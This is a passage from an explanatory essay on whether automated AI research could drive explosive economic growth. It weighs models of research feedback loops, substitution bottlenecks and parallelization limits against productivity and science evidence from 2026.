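This is a much stricter condition than the one for the whole economy, where the stock of machines can grow. At a φ of −2, growth from the software loop would die out almost at once, but the condition depends on the φ of AI software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, collects estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. That number is λ/(1−φ) in the notation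 used here, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs, with linear programming at 1.1 and image recognition at 1.4. After adjustments, including one for the limited computing power available for experiments, the note cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It concludes that the odds of acceleration from software alone are about even, which seems fair because the range extends so far on both sides of 1.

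The odds of acceleration rise as the loop widens. For chip design, the same ratio has recently been about 5, which matches the φ of 0.8 implied by the Moore's Law figures. Forethought lowers the ratio because chips are approaching physical limits, raises it because better chips also allow more capable AI, and gives this loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. It gives chip production 80%, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and improvements in the robots would add to that growth. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but, as Simon argued, invention has more than made up for scarcity in the past. With all three loops running, the estimate is 90%. These estimates leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow the process, and they cover AI progress rather than economic growth.

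### Several loops at once

The loops also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research.

An invented example with two sectors shows how this can make growth accelerate. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the yearly amount of progress in that sector by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly amount of progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more sectors, the calculation uses a matrix of all these effects, and growth becomes explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue (roughly, the combined strength of the loops) exceeds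 1.

Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite output at a finite date, within six years. The 5% matters because it lets gains in software spill over into the rest of the economy. The six-year result depends on the strength of the links between sectors, which economists have had little chance to measure, and it does not predict when software research will be fully automated.

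Toby Ord of Oxford University has since shown that the singularity is the least secure part of such results. Models of this kind treat feedback as instantaneous, but training a new AI system takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that output cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time taken by each feedback cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks is very unlikely.

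Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose that in the software example, where successive doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, each trip round the loop doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. Acceleration would stop after eight doublings, a little over three years in. Efficiency would then double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year, until it approached some physical limit. Ord's result therefore removes infinite growth from the forecast but does little to weaken the case for explosive growth in Davidson's sense, which only requires 30% a year.

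Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI capabilities with an index compiled from many benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI. By their rough calculation, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for that to happen. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and even the reported fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

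The 9% figure is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. It also describes people working with AI, whereas Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once AI does all the software research. The two results are compatible because the loop can be too weak today and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues think it is strengthening.

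They also separate the abilities that help with AI research from those useful in the wider economy. An AI system can test a faster training algorithm by running it, which shows at once whether the change worked. Much other work has no such test and may need data that better algorithms cannot supply. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time while gross world product grew at close to its usual rate.

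## The case that bottlenecks will hold growth down

Many economists expect gross world product to keep growing at close to its usual rate even if AI research accelerates, because they think the economy will still need people for some work. They call a task a weak link if output depends on it and abundance elsewhere cannot make up for it. Conversable Economist traces the idea to Kremer, who published a theory of production in 1993, the same year as his population model. He named the theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

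### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built weak links into a model of AI in which output combines many tasks and machines gradually take over more of them. The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy switches between tasks' outputs when their relative prices change. At an elasticity of one half, a 10% fall in a task's relative price raises its relative use by only about 5%, so its share of total spending shrinks. This has already happened to farming. Benjamin Jones recounts in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that in 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of gross domestic product (GDP,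 a country's yearly output) to a couple of percent.

Suppose that AI multiplies the output of some tasks by X and leaves all other tasks as they are. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP and today's output is 1, then at an elasticity of one half the new output Y follows from

1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)

As X grows without limit, s/X vanishes and

Y = 1/(1 − s)

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer. Unlimited output of tasks worth 50% of GDP would double GDP, and unlimited output of tasks worth 90% would raise it tenfold. Similarly, if half of a trip's travel time is on a train and the train becomes instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before.

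For any other elasticity σ below 1, the gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table gives output as a multiple of today's.

| Elasticity | Tasks worth 2% of GDP | Tasks worth 50% | Tasks worth 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 1.04 | 4 | 100 |

When Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report, the two disagreed over the middle column. Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson answered that with a standard elasticity of two thirds, income would quadruple. Spread over ten years, quadrupling income adds about 15 percentage points a year to growth, and a 50% gain adds about 4. In both cases the boost then ends, unless AI raises productivity in other tasks too.

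The evidence favours the lower elasticities. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a survey of earlier research that puts the elasticity between machines and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because these estimates include firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now, even though computing power has grown enormously. Charles Jones similarly notes in his 2026 essay that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. He observes that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion very quickly.

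Like that last example, the argument assumes that a person remains necessary. If machines can do every task, Aghion and colleagues' model produces the explosive growth described in the previous section. If AI does all the research but people still make the goods, output becomes infinite by a finite date only if φ is above 0. The economy-wide estimate of −2 would rule that out. If the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation is enough, and growth explodes once machines do more than a third of the tasks in both production and research if φ is one half, or more than three quarters if φ is −2.

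### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate from the historical record how quickly machines will take over the last tasks. They studied growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional machines and labour do not explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year or more. Machines receive about 35% of business income, and 35% of 3.6 points is about 1.3 points, slightly more than total productivity growth. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving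 at the same few tasks while the rest held output back.

These numbers depend on how many tasks machines performed in each decade, which nobody recorded. Jones and Tonetti had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. It estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The two economists call this measurement "heroic". If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the machines' guaranteed advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

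They also assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. The assumption is plausible, but if firms often automate tasks that need little labour, the estimated advantage of machines is too high.

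Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, letting machines take over tasks in research as well as production. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2. In their slower scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, while in the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Their figures are preliminary, and the newest come from Jones's May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

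In the slow scenario, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to about 2.6% in the 2070s. Income is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. (The 2060 gain was 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January draft and 13% in their March draft.) Income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

In the fast scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth starts at 4.7%, passes 7% in 2030 and reaches 13% in 2040. By 2040 income is about three times its old trend, and by 2050 it is more than 20 times. Those figures imply that growth passes Davidson's threshold of 30% a year by about 2050. In the March draft, income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always had to do some essential tasks.

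In the March draft, growth explodes if the combined strength of the feedbacks exceeds 1. The slow scenario has a value of 0.95, so it is closer to an explosion than a reader would guess from its numbers for this century. If the historical measurements are slightly off, the true value could be above 1, although growth would still take a long time to accelerate.

### Does the past set the pace?

The data behind these simulations end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems did much of the economy's work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks, so the model cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. Inventors in the model also cannot concentrate on the weakest link, where an invention would pay best, as Simon argued they do when copper becomes scarce.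 Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, since their number could grow much faster than the human workforce. He concedes that proposing such changes is far easier than building the model.

Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but disputes when machines will be able to do general physical work. He expects robots to match a typical person at such work around 2030, and reads the slow scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. He thinks the elasticity will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they think people will keep for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 machines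 will do better than people at any of these jobs that growth requires.

His forecast depends on robot hardware, which he considers an ordinary engineering problem. The record of such forecasts is poor. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of their job. These examples show how long the last tasks in a job can take to automate. They are weaker evidence about systems that learn new tasks without engineers designing a machine for each one.

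The two sides are close on software. In Stanford GSB's *Our AI Future* (2026), Jones estimates that AI able to do everything the best software engineer does on a computer either exists already or will within five years. He still expects a modest effect on output, because so much of the economy lies outside software.

Slow automation would not necessarily rule out explosive growth either. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which firms automate tasks with the data they collect. In the fully automated case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, but growth still explodes once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate. Davidson and colleagues also find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks.

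### Research that more minds cannot hurry

Benjamin Jones doubts that even automating every task would be enough to cause explosive growth. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but once there were a billion of them, adding another billion would not get people to work any sooner and might cause traffic jams. Travel becomes much more productive only if someone invents a faster way to travel. Growth would therefore depend on research, which needs new facts to test theories. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to decide between two theories, it would have to wait years for one.

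Aghion and colleagues add that some obstacles would remain even for a superintelligence. If people have already made the easiest discoveries, AI could get better at finding the rest, but it wouldn't increase the number left to find. Physical laws set limits too. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants improved modestly, and thermodynamics limits their efficiency. But some ideas are hard to find because a person needs decades to learn what others already know, and an AI system may not have that problem.

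Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, changes the ideas equation to account for waiting. The unmodified equation allows progress at any speed if there are enough researchers, even when λ is below 1. Trammell considers this impossible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several successive rounds.

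Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting a month, and each result points to one of ten possible next experiments. A larger team could save a month by running all ten follow-ups without waiting for the result. Saving two months in a row this way would take a hundred experiments at once, and saving three would take a thousand. Extra researchers can therefore shorten the project, but the number needed rises steeply with each month saved, and this works only if the next experiment doesn't physically require the product of the last.

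Coordination is the other limit on growth. A million AI researchers help only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. Copies of one system tend to share biases. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing work among them. Examples of this technology include simulators that replace physical tests and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If it improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth explodes later. If it improves even more slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

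Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the additional agents start to duplicate work. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers can share their notes instantly and may become better at choosing experiments. His argument therefore mainly weakens confident predictions of when the explosion will happen. It also weakens the case for a fast software loop more than the case for a slower expansion in which people have time to build laboratories.

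Benjamin Jones also objected that aircraft owners, pilots, doctors and lawyers would try to stop 30% growth because it would make their property or skills lose value almost at once. Davidson replied that a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others until they copied it or became insignificant by comparison. Simon, following Hume, credited Europe's rise to the same kind of rivalry between states. Davidson also argued that growth needn't require much invention, since average income would rise a hundredfold if everyone on Earth consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. Jones answered that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or insecure property, and that nobody has explained how AI would solve these problems. He conceded that 30% growth is more plausible for about a decade than for a century.

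### What the evidence from 2026 can settle

AI systems now produce new ideas by themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). These results settle Simon's aside about computers and mean that AI systems can count towards L in the ideas equation, at least in mathematics. But a mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check a proof within hours, so mathematics lacks the bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones and Trammell describe.

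One of these results also shows a limit to discovery. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. The previous best method took about n^2.37. The proof also establishes that no method can have an exponent below 2.25.

Outside mathematics, testing does seem to be falling behind. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% reported that it had shrunk. This is consistent with experiments being a weak link. But the backlog could also grow while progress speeds up, since scientists may be testing more hypotheses than before and thinking of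 even more. The survey didn't count completed tests, so it can't show whether this is happening.

Paper counts are an even worse measure. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. The site then limited each author to two submissions a month, complaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) of "thin papers of narrow scope". The increase shows that AI makes papers easier to produce and that people have limited time to read them, but not whether useful ideas are also arriving faster.

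If AI were already transforming the whole economy, the effect should appear in productivity figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is faster than the 1.5% a year of the 2010s but slower than the boom of 1995–2004, when productivity grew about twice as fast as in the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026), *Understanding AI and Productivity*. One year's figure is too noisy to attribute the improvement to AI. But 2.1% is far below the 4.7% at which the "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario begins, so machines in general are not yet improving the way computers do.

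Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 0.3% estimate is small because most of the spending goes to imported equipment, which counts as other countries' output, so the effect on gross world product is larger. It also measures spending on the machines, whether or not they produce any ideas. The AI loop requires those machines to do research without people, and until they do, both Davidson and Jones would predict slow growth.
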